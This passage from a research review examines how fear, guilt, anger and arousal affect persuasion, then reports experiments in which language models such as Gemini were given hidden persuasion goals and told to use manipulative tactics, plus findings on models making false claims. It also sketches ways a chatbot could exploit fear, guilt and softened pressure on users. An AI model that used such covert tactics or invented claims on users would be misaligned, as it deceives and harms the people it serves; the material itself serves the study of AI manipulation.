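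Fear may not have caused all of the 0.30. A frightening message also carries information, and it often evokes more than one feeling. Shen and Dillard describe a study of HIV and AIDS announcements written as fear appeals, in which only about two-thirds of the announcements produced fear and three-quarters changed three or more emotions. Disgust or anger could account for part of the effect or reduce it, and anger probably reduces it. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) reports that the angrier a message made people, the less it tended to persuade them, with a correlation of −0.23 across 42 samples. The same review found that messages about what people stand to lose provoked no more resistance than messages about what they stand to gain, so people don't seem to be annoyed simply by the description of a bad outcome.

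### More fear soon stops helping

Only 21 samples compared at least three levels of fear in the same study, and in them the most frightening message did no better than the moderate one. The levels have to be compared within a study because one researcher's "high" may be another's "moderate". Combining this result with the wider finding that fear appeals work, Tannenbaum and colleagues suggest that the effect of depicted fear rises and then levels off.

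The interval around that result includes both a modest gain and a modest loss. In a 1965 vaccination study by Leventhal's group, a sample of 59 people who had already been vaccinated had a d of −2.58, while the other 20 results all lie between −0.72 and 1.06. Removing that sample moves the simple average from about −0.06 to about 0.06, which is still close to zero, so the plateau doesn't depend on it.

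One possible explanation is that ethics rules keep experimental messages too mild to show what serious fear can do. *How Scary Are Threat Appeals?* makes this less likely, because its pooled measure of fear was 2.15 for experimental messages and 2.01 for real events such as wars and hurricanes. The review itself concludes that persuasion probably keeps rising with fear, as earlier meta-analyses had found. But many of those analyses relied on studies with only two levels of fear, which can't show where an effect levels off. Another possible explanation is that the "high" messages in the 21 samples frightened people no more than the "moderate" ones. This is hard to rule out because few studies measured felt fear.

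Shen and Dillard object that nearly all of this research compares different people, whereas the drive model describes what happens within one person as fear rises and then subsides. Two people can report the same peak of fear even though only one was reassured afterwards. To test the model, they reanalysed an experiment in which students read about the dangers of influenza and then about the benefits of a free vaccination on campus. The students rated their fear before the message, after the threat and after the advice. Those whose fear rose and then fell had more favourable attitudes to the vaccination. Their peak fear separately predicted whether they intended to get it.

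This supports Janis and Feshbach's explanation better than it supports their result. Fear may help persuade people if something then relieves it. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one data set and the researchers did not assign students at random to feel relief. The pattern predicted attitudes only among students who were afraid of needles. Still, the evidence suggests that a persuader gains more by offering a way out than by making the message more frightening. A chatbot could frighten a user in one reply and offer the way out in the next.

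### Does fear work on people who doubt they can cope?

The main opponents of this favourable view of fear appeals are Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok. In a post for Sciencer (2016), Peters argues that the criteria for including studies in earlier reviews were not strict enough. A study that varies only the threat cannot test the theory that fear works only when people can cope. The right test is a full factorial experiment, which assigns people to four groups that combine high or low threat with strong or weak coping information.

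Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, included only studies of this kind that also measured behaviour, and found six. Threat changed behaviour when people's ability to cope was high (d = 0.31) but had no detectable effect when it was low. Coping information had a much larger effect (d = 0.71), but only when the threat was high. They concluded that campaigners should use threatening messages only after a pilot study shows that the campaign makes people feel able to act. *Fear Appeals*, a university textbook chapter, attributes a stronger warning to them, that high threat with low ability to cope can lead people to harm their health, but their pooled results showed no detectable effect under those conditions.

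Six studies is a small number, and the larger review found a clearly positive effect even without coping statements. But the two results conflict less than they seem to, because a message without a coping statement can still reach people who feel able to cope. Someone who reads a frightening leaflet about tetanus, for example, probably already believes that the vaccine works and that a clinic will provide it. The larger review's effect of 0.21 may come largely from such people, so it doesn't show that fear influences someone who believes nothing will help.

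A few experiments come closer to that case, because their messages said that the advised action was difficult or did not work well. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, coded these two kinds of message separately. In ten comparisons where the message said that the action was difficult, the average effect was 0.09, with an interval that included zero, as Peters and colleagues would expect. But in 17 comparisons where the message cast doubt on whether the action worked, the effect was still 0.23. Bigsby and Albarracín are cautious about this surprising result because the comparisons are few and the frightening messages may have been more persuasive in other ways.

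Their review covers 158 comparisons and 19,736 people, and leaves out studies that measured only attitudes. The average effect on intentions and behaviour was 0.31. Fear appeals worked better when they included a statement that the action was effective (0.35, compared with 0.18 without one). Saying that the action was easy made no detectable difference. This challenges Witte's model, in which people need both kinds of reassurance. However, only one of the 84 manuscripts varied the two kinds independently, so the review had little evidence on this point.

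Bigsby and Albarracín also looked at 19 comparisons in which everyone received a frightening message and the researchers varied the coping information. Positive coping information raised intentions and behaviour by a d of 0.79. Some of the comparison messages actively discouraged the action, which may have inflated the figure, but it is close to the 0.71 that Peters and colleagues found. In both reviews, once people face a serious threat, telling them what works appears to influence them more than the threat does. That part of the effect is not emotional leverage, although the fear may make people more willing to listen.

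In 2018, Kok, Peters and colleagues published another attack on fear appeals, which drew a series of replies. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* notes that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective. Researchers largely agree that fear does least for people who feel unable to act, but they still disagree about whether it helps those people a little, has no effect or harms them.

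### Could missing studies explain the result?

Journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect, so a meta-analysis can make the effect look larger than it is. If small studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished, the remaining small studies would show unusually large effects. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no such pattern, and 9% of the articles they analyzed were unpublished. Bigsby and Albarracín also fitted a model that estimates how much less likely a study is to appear if its result is not statistically significant. One version gave some sign of missing studies, but correcting for them barely changed the estimate, which stayed between 0.24 and 0.25.

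These checks make it unlikely that the whole effect is an illusion. They are less informative about its size, because tests for missing studies work poorly when results vary as much as they do here. The second review also doesn't independently confirm the first, because it used more than half of the same samples, its own search added only 15 comparisons, and Albarracín worked on both.

Research on terror management theory, a related area, gives some reason for caution. The theory predicts that reminders of death change how people think and behave. *Managing the terror of publication bias* (2025) assessed between 643 and 825 experiments on the theory and describes conflicting evidence from recent attempts to replicate the results. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested several of the theory's predictions about fear appeals and found no support for any of them.

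Recent single experiments have had mixed results. In *Are Fear Campaigns Effective for Increasing Adherence to COVID-Related Mitigation Measures?*, a more threatening article left people's intentions unchanged, but this was a weak test because the article raised the perceived threat of COVID-19 by only a third of a point, about a tenth of a standard deviation. *When information security depends on font size* tested computer-security warnings on nearly 1,500 people. A prominent, threatening warning produced slightly more fear and slightly stronger intentions to take precautions than a discreet, mild one. The threatening version was also easier to notice, so the result can't be attributed to fear alone.

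### One-time acts and habits

The action a fear appeal recommends may matter as much as how the appeal is presented. Appeals that recommended a single act, such as a vaccination, had about twice the effect (d = 0.43) of those that recommended a repeated one, such as regular exercise (d = 0.21). If 10% of people would have acted anyway, the larger effect raises that to about 20% and the smaller to about 14%. The difference is probably due to effort, since a frightened person can book a vaccination the same day but has to keep finding the motivation to exercise long after the message.

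The original dental study fits this pattern, since it asked students to change a daily habit. Across 14 samples on dental hygiene, Tannenbaum and colleagues found an average effect of just 0.06. But nobody randomly varied whether the same message recommended a single act or repeated ones. Messages about single acts may differ in other ways, such as being about diseases that people already take seriously. The comparison therefore gives good reason to expect a difference, but it is weaker evidence that the number of acts causes it.

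If the pattern holds outside health, fear gives a manipulator more influence over one-time decisions, such as sending money, sharing a password or buying a supplement, than over repeated behaviour, such as what someone eats or whether they go to work. This difference does not always protect people, because a single act can have lasting consequences. A frightened user who signs up for a subscription decides once, and the payments continue without further persuasion. Tannenbaum and colleagues suggest that campaigners look for ways to present a recurring behaviour as a single act, and a seller could do the same.

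If moderate fear achieves about as much as extreme fear, a rule against only the most horrifying chatbot messages would spare users distress but do little to reduce a manipulator's influence. A rule about what a model may offer as the remedy could reduce it more, because a promise that the remedy works, like the false one in the supplement advertisement, is an important part of an effective fear appeal.

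### What may not carry over to manipulation

Most of these experiments promoted something that was good for the participants. They warned about smoking, unsafe sex or cancer, and recommended things that many participants probably already thought they should do. Of the 248 samples in the largest review, 202 concerned health. The average effect was about the same for the other topics (0.31, compared with 0.28 for health), but these were mostly topics such as the environment and general safety, where the advice was also well meant. A manipulator often has to push people towards something they have no good reason to do, and fear may be less effective at that.

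A few studies go beyond reminding people of dangers they already accept and come closer to deception. In some, researchers warned participants about invented or little-known diseases, and in one they told people that drinking coffee would probably make them ill. But participants had reason to trust what they read in a university experiment, and little time or reason to check it.

Many of the fear appeals studied were public service announcements, and too few studies described the source of the message in enough detail for Tannenbaum and colleagues to compare, say, a government agency with a company. They expect warnings from a respected institution or a close friend to work better than warnings from someone with something to sell. A chatbot could seem like any of these to its user. The participants were also young, with an average age of 23. Samples from the general population showed a smaller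 effect (0.14) than samples of university students (0.34), although the intervals overlap.

Finally, nearly all of these messages were fixed in advance. If someone doubts that the advice would work for them, a chatbot can respond to that doubt with a true or false coping statement, which a leaflet can't do. The user can also push back, ask for evidence or become annoyed. The average effect of a leaflet could therefore be smaller or larger than the effect of fear in a conversation.

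## What arousal and other emotions do to judgement

Persuaders can also appeal to feelings other than fear. Scammers often rely on excitement, political campaigns on anger, and charities on guilt. The same feeling can make a message more persuasive in one setting and less in another, depending on how it affects a person's judgement.

### Four ways a feeling can change a judgement

Petty and Briñol organise the research with the elaboration likelihood model, which Petty developed with John Cacioppo. Elaboration means thinking about the merits of a message. People do more of it when the subject affects them and they have attention to spare. In this model, a feeling can influence people in several ways, depending largely on how much they think about the message.

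People can treat a feeling as evidence about the thing they are judging. When they are hardly thinking, a pleasant feeling makes them judge a message more favourably and an unpleasant one less favourably, even if something else caused the feeling. When they think carefully, they consider whether the feeling is relevant, and an unpleasant one can then count in the message's favour. In a 1997 experiment by Leonard Martin and colleagues, sad people rated a sad story more highly than happy people did, presumably because a sad story is supposed to make its readers sad. By the same logic, fear should make a warning more persuasive only when people think enough to see that following the advice would remove the danger.

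A feeling can also bias which thoughts come to mind. Good moods make good outcomes seem more likely, and bad moods do the opposite. In a 1994 experiment, a message about the benefits of adopting a policy persuaded happy people more than sad people, but a message about the costs of rejecting it persuaded sad people more. In 2004, David DeSteno and colleagues made people sad or angry and found that sad people responded better to arguments about saddening consequences, and angry people to arguments about angering ones. Both effects appeared among people who enjoy thinking hard, so careful thought does not protect people from the influence of their moods. But people who notice the bias may overcorrect and end up less favourable than if they had felt nothing.

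Petty and colleagues showed in 1993 that a mood can have the same effect on careful and careless people for different reasons. They placed a pen advertisement in either a funny or a neutral television programme. Some participants expected to choose a pen as a gift afterwards, while others expected to choose coffee. The funny programme made both groups like the pen more. It also gave those expecting to choose a pen more favourable thoughts about it, but didn't change the others' thoughts.

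When people have no strong reason to study or ignore a message, their mood can affect how carefully they read it. Researchers test this by giving some participants strong arguments and others weak ones, since only careful readers respond much to the difference. Sad people usually read more carefully than happy people, so a good mood tends to make weak arguments more persuasive and strong ones less so. The pattern can reverse when the message is uplifting, because happy people are then glad to read it closely.

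Studies disagree about whether anger makes people read more or less carefully, and on average it makes no detectable difference. Petty and Briñol suggest that the results conflict because anger is unpleasant, which makes people doubt their current views, but also makes people feel confident, so they see no need for new information. In one of their experiments, angry students examined arguments more closely than surprised students after a word puzzle that drew their attention to feelings, but less closely after a puzzle about thinking.

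A feeling that comes after a message can change how much people trust their thoughts about it. Briñol and colleagues gave students strong or weak arguments for compulsory campus identity cards, then asked them to recall a happy or a sad event. Happiness made students more favourable to the cards if they had read the strong arguments and less favourable if they had read the weak ones. If a chatbot makes a poor argument and then cheers the user up, the user could therefore become surer that the argument was poor.

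Arousal can strengthen whatever reaction a person already has. Petty and Briñol say it is unclear whether arousal makes people more confident in their thoughts or changes how much they think. A burst of energy may help people examine a message, while stress may stop them from doing so.

The theory allows so many routes that it can explain almost any result after the fact, so the most informative tests control how much people think and when the feeling arises. Later research has also cast doubt on some of the classic evidence. In 1983, Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore reported that people they telephoned on sunny days were more satisfied with their lives than people telephoned on rainy days, unless the interviewer had first drawn attention to the weather. Stevie Yap and colleagues (2017) ran nine tests of whether mood changes people's judgements of their own well-being and found no reliable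 effect. The idea that people mistake a passing mood for evidence about something else rests partly on studies like Schwarz and Clore's, although these measured judgements of well-being rather than persuasion.

### Music and pictures in political advertisements

In *Striking a Responsive Chord*, Brader (2005) tested whether music and images can change political choices when the words stay the same. In summer 1998, he recruited 286 adults in Massachusetts before a Democratic primary for governor. He told them the study was about television news and showed them half of a 30-minute broadcast, with a campaign advertisement in one of the breaks.

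In the fear experiment, a narrator read a gloomy script about crime, drugs and schools. One group heard it with neutral pictures and no music, and the other with discordant music and grainy black-and-white pictures of violence and drug use. The enthusiasm experiment used an optimistic script with either the same neutral pictures or uplifting music and colourful images of children. Each experiment kept its script constant, so it came close to measuring leverage. Brader used a different script for each emotion because frightening music would have sounded absurd behind a cheerful script, so the two emotions cannot be compared directly.

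The table gives the change, in percentage points, that the emotional music and pictures produced. Asterisks mark the differences that Brader reports as statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Outcome | Fear (118 people) | Enthusiasm (116 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the candidate in the advertisement | +26* | −10 |
| Kept the same preference as before | −8 | +16* |
| Said they would definitely vote | +8 | +29* |
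| Remembered a related news story | +21* | −13 |

Fear persuaded people, while enthusiasm made them more willing to vote and more attached to their existing preference. Viewers of the frightening version also based their choice more on the candidates' policies and character, and less on their earlier preference. Brader points out that general arousal cannot explain such different effects. The results also complicate the idea that emotional appeals bypass reasoning, since the frightened viewers seem to have paid more attention to relevant considerations. But the pictures that prompted this attention gave them no new information about either candidate.

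The 26-point effect is weaker evidence than it first appears. Each version had only 52 to 64 viewers, and Brader's test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10 to 42 points. A separate model predicted each viewer's choice from their earlier preference and the advertisement they saw. In that model, the advertisement had a somewhat larger effect with the frightening cues than without them, but the difference was well within chance. The frightening version raised reported anxiety only modestly, from 0.56 to 1.00 on a short rating scale. Only 30% of viewers could name a preferred candidate beforehand, so most had little existing preference to overcome.

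Brader based his predictions on the theory of affective intelligence, according to which anxiety makes voters set habit aside and think afresh. In 2008, Jonathan Ladd and Gabriel Lenz disputed the survey evidence for this theory. They argued that anxiety about a candidate might simply lower people's opinion of the candidate, or people might report anxiety because they already disliked him or her. Brader's random assignment rules out the second explanation but is less decisive against the first.

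Later experiments give the broader claim mixed support. In a preregistered project, Stantcheva, Algan and colleagues (2025) found that negative emotions increased support for policies as different as trade protection, immigration restrictions, redistribution and climate measures. Anger had a much stronger influence than fear, and positive emotions had little effect on policy views. In *Split Feelings*, Ryan and Krupnikov (2021) predicted that the emotional tone of political advertisements would be the main influence on people's gut reactions, as distinct from their stated opinions. The prediction failed, and familiarity improved gut reactions instead.

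Real advertisements also seem to move far fewer people than Brader's did. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020) tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 US presidential campaign on about 34,000 people and found that they changed vote choice by less than one percentage point on average. Their study measured the total effect of each advertisement in a race between two famous candidates, so it does not contradict Brader's. His experiment is still evidence that music and pictures can matter when people know little about their options, but the 2020 result is a reason not to use it to estimate how much they usually matter.

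### Arousal and fraudulent offers

Fraud is a more direct test of manipulation, because the persuader wants people to do something against their own interests. Kircanski, Notthoff and colleagues (2017), in *Emotional Arousal May Increase Susceptibility to Fraud in Older and Younger Adults*, recruited 116 people aged 65 to 85 and 115 aged 30 to 40. The participants played eight rounds of a reaction game for money, which the researchers had rigged:

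- The excitement group lost a large sum, such as $5, and then gradually won money to the sound of applause or a cash register.
- The frustration group won a large sum and then gradually lost money to the sound of booing or a buzzer.
- The calm group won or lost little or nothing, with no sound effects.

After each round, participants looked for 30 seconds at an advertisement that the US Federal Trade Commission had judged misleading, such as one that exaggerated how much fuel a car product would save. They then used seven-point scales to rate how much they believed the claim and how likely they would be to buy the product if cost were no concern. Because the arousal came from the rounds, it was incidental to the advertisement.

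Among participants who reacted to the game as intended, both excitement and frustration increased the stated intention to buy, but neither made people believe the advertisements more. If this is right, arousal doesn't make people more gullible in the ordinary sense. They may find the product more attractive or care less about their doubts, but the researchers didn't measure either.

The biggest problem is that the main analysis included only people who reacted as intended. It excluded about 45% of people in the two arousing groups, who did not become sufficiently aroused, and people in the calm group who did not stay calm. That left 20 to 26 people for each combination of age and condition, and the effect was weaker when the researchers included everyone. Excluding people based on their reactions also loses some of the protection of random assignment, because people who get worked up over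 a game may be more willing to say they would buy things in any mood. Kircanski and colleagues found no background differences between those who reacted and those who did not, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

The role of arousal is also uncertain. In the frustration group, greater arousal and unpleasantness were each associated with a stronger intention to buy. In the excitement group, neither arousal nor pleasantness separately predicted that intention. The evidence about age is less clear than the paper's title suggests. According to an earlier announcement of the research, reported by Investment Executive, heightened emotion had no significant effect on younger adults. The published paper reports no significant difference between the effects in the two age groups, but this does not show that there was an effect in each group.

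Surveys of real victims also link emotional arousal to losing money in scams, but they cannot show that arousal caused the losses. Williams, Choi-Allum and colleagues (2022), in *A Moment's Notice*, surveyed 3,280 American adults, of whom 1,085 had lost money to a scam. The victims reported stronger emotional arousal, and an average of 4.0 stressful life events compared with 1.9 for the others. People who have lost money may remember the encounter as more emotional than it was, and stress may go with other risks, such as being short of money.

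*Psychological Processes of Telecommunications Fraud* (2026) reports interviews in which victims described urgent transfers and large promised rewards, which fits an emotional explanation. But in the accompanying survey of students, mostly women, the traits consistently associated with being a victim were gullibility and a weaker inclination to seek the truth. The results for difficulty controlling emotions gave no independent support to that explanation. Such difficulty is a trait rather than a momentary state, so a scammer could still succeed by upsetting someone who is usually calm.

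### Guilt and where it provokes resistance

A guilt appeal first leads people to feel that they have done something wrong or failed in a duty, then offers a way to make amends. Guilt is usually about something a person did, whereas shame is about what kind of person they are. Guilt tends to be stronger when the person controlled what happened and when they are close to the victim, which may help explain why companion apps can use it.

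Peng, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *When guilt works*, pooled 26 studies of guilt appeals with 7,512 participants and found an average effect of g = 0.19 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.28). Hedges' g is nearly the same as d. The result isn't directly comparable with the 0.29 for fear appeals, because it combines attitudes, intentions and behaviour with other outcomes, including how guilty people felt. A message that made people feel guilty without changing what they did would still have raised the average.

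Making people feel guiltier may not make them more compliant. Robin Coulter and Mary Beth Pinto found in 1995 that advertisements with a moderate guilt appeal made working mothers feel guiltier than advertisements with a strong one, which tended to make them angry. Daniel O'Keefe's meta-analysis found that more explicit guilt appeals produced more guilt but less persuasion. Peng and colleagues describe experiments by Graton and Ric in which guilt made people more attentive to subtle reminders of ways to make amends. But an outright demand, such as a request for a donation, could make people feel coerced.

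The usual explanation is reactance, a concept that the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced in 1966. Reactance is an angry urge to restore a freedom that someone seems to be taking away. Suppose a user mentions that they are thinking of cancelling a subscription, and the chatbot replies that they can't leave after everything it has done for them. The user would go through the following steps:

1. They believe they are free to cancel, and this freedom matters to them.
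2. They notice that the reply puts pressure on it.
3. They become angry and start to think of objections.
4. They restore the freedom, for instance by cancelling at once, or by deciding that they never liked the product.

This can leave the user further from what the persuader wanted than if it had said nothing. It also fits the review of reactance discussed with fear appeals, which found that messages tended to persuade less the angrier they made people.

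Reactance is an unreliable protection against manipulation, however, because people have to notice the pressure. A persuader can reduce reactance by dropping the word "must" and leaving the conclusion to the audience. Christopher Carpenter's 2013 meta-analysis found that people were more likely to agree to a request when told they were free to refuse. Someone who tells a friend "it's up to you" is usually being polite, but a manipulator could use the same words to make a guilt trip work better. A rule that removed only the bluntest guilt trips from a chatbot's replies might therefore remove the ones users were most likely to resist.

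### When anger helps a persuader

Anger can also help a persuader. *Meta-analysis of anger and persuasion* (Walter, Tukachinsky and colleagues, 2018) found positive effects when the arguments were strong, the anger was relevant to the subject, and the message told people what they could do about the problem, much like the coping statements in fear appeals. But the strength of the arguments mattered only at lower levels of anger. Very angry people may have stopped distinguishing good arguments from bad ones, which would be more worrying than a change of opinion.

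These results probably differ from those on reactance because the anger is aimed at a different target. A campaign that makes people angry at a polluting company gives them a reason to support the campaign, while one that scolds them for driving to work gives them a reason to resent it. A manipulator could exploit this by telling a user that their friends or family have treated them badly.

A persuader can also express anger at the person it wants to influence. *The advantages and disadvantages of interpersonal anger* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2023) pooled 67 papers covering 15,462 people and found that the targets of anger made larger concessions. They were also less helpful, saw the situation as less fair, and thought less of the angry person, including their competence. The size of these effects depended on culture and on which side had more power. Anger might therefore suit a scammer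 who needs one payment better than a company that wants to keep a customer.

Matthew Rocklage, Derek Rucker and Loran Nordgren (2018) found that intending to persuade made people use more emotional language. In a preregistered experiment, participants kept using it even where it might backfire with their audience. The frequency of emotional language in persuasive writing is therefore poor evidence that it persuades. Language models learn from text that people wrote, much of it to persuade, so they may pick up the same habit, and a high cue rate could partly reflect this.

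### Quick choices and settled opinions

Judging by these results, arousal probably matters more for choices people make on the spot than for opinions they have already settled. In the fraud experiment, arousal increased the intention to buy without increasing belief. Brader's frightening pictures persuaded viewers in a race where few had a firm preference. Fear appeals also have larger effects on single acts than on habits. This pattern fits Petty and Briñol's theory, in which feelings that work as quick cues have weaker effects on lasting attitudes.

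The evidence is still mostly indirect. Kircanski and colleagues asked people what they would buy but did not let them spend money, and a one-line answer about whether a product works is not a settled opinion. A better test would excite a randomly chosen group of participants, offer everyone a real purchase, and measure both what they bought and whether their long-held views changed. Stantcheva and colleagues' results also count against too sharp a distinction, since negative emotions shifted views on political issues that many people had probably thought about before.

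If the difference is real, waiting before acting should protect people. Kircanski and colleagues advise consumers to put off large purchases until the next day and support mandatory cooling-off periods, although they note that outright fraudsters would ignore such rules. Waiting would help less if a feeling had biased people's thoughts while they were thinking carefully, because the next day they might still have what seemed to be good reasons to buy.

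## Whether fear and guilt help language models persuade

Most experiments on fear, guilt and anger used messages written in advance, so they cannot show how well appeals to these emotions work when a chatbot writes its messages during the conversation. Several teams have now tested this by giving models hidden goals, persuasive strategies or lists of manipulative tactics and having them talk to real people.

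### A model with instructions to manipulate

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the most direct test, using Gemini 3 Pro, a model from late 2025. They ran nine studies, one for each combination of three countries (the UK, the US and India) and three subjects (public policy, finance and health), with 10,101 people in total.

Participants first gave a rating from 0 to 100. In the policy studies, they rated their support for a proposal, such as letting the police use live facial recognition in public places. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum, $1,000 in the US, between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health studies, they said which of two invented supplements they preferred, one of which was more effective but had worse side effects. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three groups:

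- The card group turned over a set of information cards that favoured one side.
- The covert-goal group exchanged at least five messages with Gemini, which had instructions to argue for one side without saying so. It also had instructions not to invent information or deceive anyone.
- The tactics group talked to Gemini with the same kind of covert goal and explicit instructions to use manipulative tactics.

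The eight tactics were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, maligning other groups, sowing doubt about the people and institutions around the user, making users doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. An appeal to fear counted only if it exaggerated a danger or made one up.

Afterwards, participants gave their rating again and took two behavioural tests. In the first, they were asked to commit in principle, for example by signing a petition or agreeing to see an adviser. In the second, they could donate part of their bonus for taking part, invest it, or spend it on a trial of the supplement. Participants learned only at the end that the charities, funds and supplements were fictitious.

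The cards were also one-sided, so comparing them with the chatbot shows how much a conversation outperforms a short, biased text. Comparing the two chatbot groups is more informative about manipulation. In the policy studies, the cue rate was 8.8% in the covert-goal group and 30.3% in the tactics group. Fear, guilt and maligning were the most common tactics in both groups.

The instructions had much less effect on the participants than on the model's behavior. The table shows the percentage of people with each outcome, calculated from Akbulut and colleagues' published counts. A view "strengthened" if someone who was neutral or already leaned the right way moved at least halfway to that end of the scale. It "flipped" if someone who leaned the other way crossed the midpoint. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences between the two chatbot groups.

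| Outcome | Cards | Covert goal | Covert goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: view strengthened | 47 | 55 | 56 |
| Policy: view flipped | 31 | 46 | 49 |
| Policy: signed a petition | 34 | 39 | 40 |
| Policy: donated | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| Finance: view strengthened | 17 | 42 | 49* |
| Finance: view flipped | 35 | 62 | 65 |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17 | 19 | 20 |
| Finance: invested the bonus | 52 | 60 | 62 |
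| Health: view strengthened | 58 | 50 | 59* |
| Health: view flipped | 46 | 41 | 55* |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20 | 21 | 21 |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10 | 10 | 11 |

Only three of the twelve differences between the chatbot groups were significant, all in people's beliefs or preferences. The tactics had no detectable effect on their behavior.

The two exceptions in health are hard to interpret. Without the tactics, the chatbot was worse than the cards at strengthening a preference. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safety training on health may have kept it close to its instructions and made it dull. Participants found it repetitive and unhelpful. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they were written as focus group reviews. With the tactics, the chatbot matched the cards on one measure and beat them on the other. Participants rated it as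 more knowledgeable (3.3 out of 5, compared with 2.8) and slightly less repetitive. The instructions to use the tactics may therefore have helped by making a stilted conversation livelier.

It is also unclear whether fear or guilt had anything to do with the exceptions. The researchers used another language model to detect the tactics. They had checked this detector only on policy, so they measured cue rates only in the policy studies. How often Gemini used any tactic in the finance and health conversations is therefore unknown.

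The other nine differences may not be zero, since the tactics group was at least slightly ahead on all twelve outcomes. The outcomes aren't independent, because each participant contributed to several, but the consistent lead may reflect a small benefit. Among people who started out against the model's side on a policy, the share who switched sides was about 3 percentage points higher with the tactics (95% confidence interval roughly −3 to 9, calculated from the published counts). By comparison, the chatbot without the tactics beat the cards by 14 points. Manipulative tactics could add enough to interest a political campaign, but they are unlikely to be the main reason the chatbot persuaded people.

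The instructions covered more than emotion, so this difference is not quite leverage as defined earlier. They also included pressure to conform, which is different from fear, and maligning a group, which involves making new claims about it. If one tactic made replies more persuasive and another made them less so, the average would hide both effects. The researchers also pooled the three countries for this comparison, so they could have missed an effect in a single country. On policy and health, participants in India were more likely than the others to commit themselves or give up money, although their existing views strengthened less often.

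### Why fear and guilt went with less persuasion

Akbulut and colleagues found that beliefs changed less in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more in those where it maligned others or sowed doubt about the user's surroundings. No tactic was significantly associated with behaviour.

The researchers did not randomly assign which conversations would contain a guilt trip. Whether Gemini used one may have depended on how the conversation was going, so the results do not establish that fear and guilt backfire. A backfire effect would fit the research on reactance, and the success of maligning would fit the finding that anger persuades when it is aimed at someone else.

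If a model used guilt mainly on users who resisted its arguments, guilt would be associated with failure even if it had no effect or helped a little. Suppose Gemini is arguing for facial recognition with two users. The first agrees after two messages, before Gemini has tried guilt. The second, who was always less likely to change their mind, keeps objecting, and Gemini eventually asks how they would feel if a missing child were never found. Similarly, patients who receive the strongest drugs often do worse than others because they were sicker to begin with.

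The subject of the conversation could have a similar effect. A model can appeal to fear more easily when discussing police surveillance than high-speed rail, and people may hold firmer views about surveillance. The same doubt applies to the positive correlations. An American who already distrusts the media may prompt Gemini to criticise journalists, and may also be easy to persuade that the government should stop funding public broadcasters.

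Random assignment to groups allows a partial check on whether fear and guilt strongly put people off. If they did, the tactics group should have been harder to persuade, because the cue rate more than tripled and these were among the most common tactics, but it wasn't. Either the correlations partly reflect which users received the appeals, or the tactics that worked made up for those that didn't. An experiment that forbade one tactic at a time could separate these explanations.

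The detector also adds some uncertainty. Its labels were correct for about 95% of clear examples but matched human raters' labels for only 57% of a set chosen to include difficult cases. Random errors like these usually make correlations look weaker than they are.

### Facts, stories and moral appeals in political conversations

The *Levers* experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues did randomly assign how a model argued, but they compared strategies broader than single tactics. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults took part, some more than once. Each time, they discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after.

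Each model received one of eight instructions. The simplest told it only to be as persuasive as possible, and models with this instruction moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a group that had no persuasive conversation. Five of the other instructions bear on the role of emotion:

- **Information** meant presenting plenty of facts and evidence. This was the most successful strategy, at 10.6 points.
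- **Storytelling** meant sharing personal experiences and building a narrative. It was at least 0.9 points less persuasive than information, as were all the other strategies.
- **Moral reframing** meant presenting the position in terms of the listener's own values. It did significantly worse than the simplest instruction.
- **Deep canvassing** meant drawing out the listener's views at length before arguing. It also did significantly worse than the simplest instruction, perhaps because it left less of a short conversation for the argument.
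- **Norms** meant showing that other people, especially similar or important ones, agreed with the position.

To find out why information worked, the researchers counted 466,769 checkable claims in the conversations. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more change in opinion. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when instructed to use information, and fewer than 10 otherwise. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the experimental conditions, and 75% among models that their commercial developers had trained for conversation.

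This is strong evidence that information matters, but the researchers did not set the number of claims directly. An instruction to use facts may also make a model sound more expert or write longer replies. The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.77, but the estimate is imprecise, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.99, because there were so few strategies to compare.

The researchers found further support by training a second model to predict which reply would be most persuasive, then using it to choose from at least 12 candidates at every turn. With open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and the number of claims by about one per conversation, although they hadn't told the second model to prefer facts. But all the candidates at a given turn came from a model following the same strategy, so the second model never chose between a factual reply and a storytelling one.

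Across all the experiments, 81% of the claims were accurate, but the most persuasive models became less accurate when instructed to rely on facts. With that instruction, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% with the other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 56% and 70% in one study, and 72% and 82% in another.

The false claims do not seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of packing in as many claims as possible. Measures of emotional tactics also do not detect inaccuracy. A calm reply full of false statistics could contain none of the eight tactics that DeepMind counted, but because it misrepresents the facts, it would be manipulative under El-Sayed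 and colleagues' definition if it also damaged the reader's judgement.

None of the eight instructions isolated emotion. A story is likely to be more emotional than a list of statistics, but it also has different content and probably fewer facts. The information instruction did not rule out emotion, since a checkable claim can also frighten people. The experiments therefore do not show that a factual reply would have worked as well without any fear its facts caused. Hackenburg and colleagues add that models may be particularly disadvantaged when they use the psychological strategies, for example if people see AI as less empathic than a human.

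### Hidden goals in personal advice

A model arguing about tax or policing can draw on many public facts. It has fewer to offer someone deciding how to handle a quarrel with a friend, so emotional appeals might matter more. Two experiments gave models hidden goals in conversations closer to that kind of personal decision.

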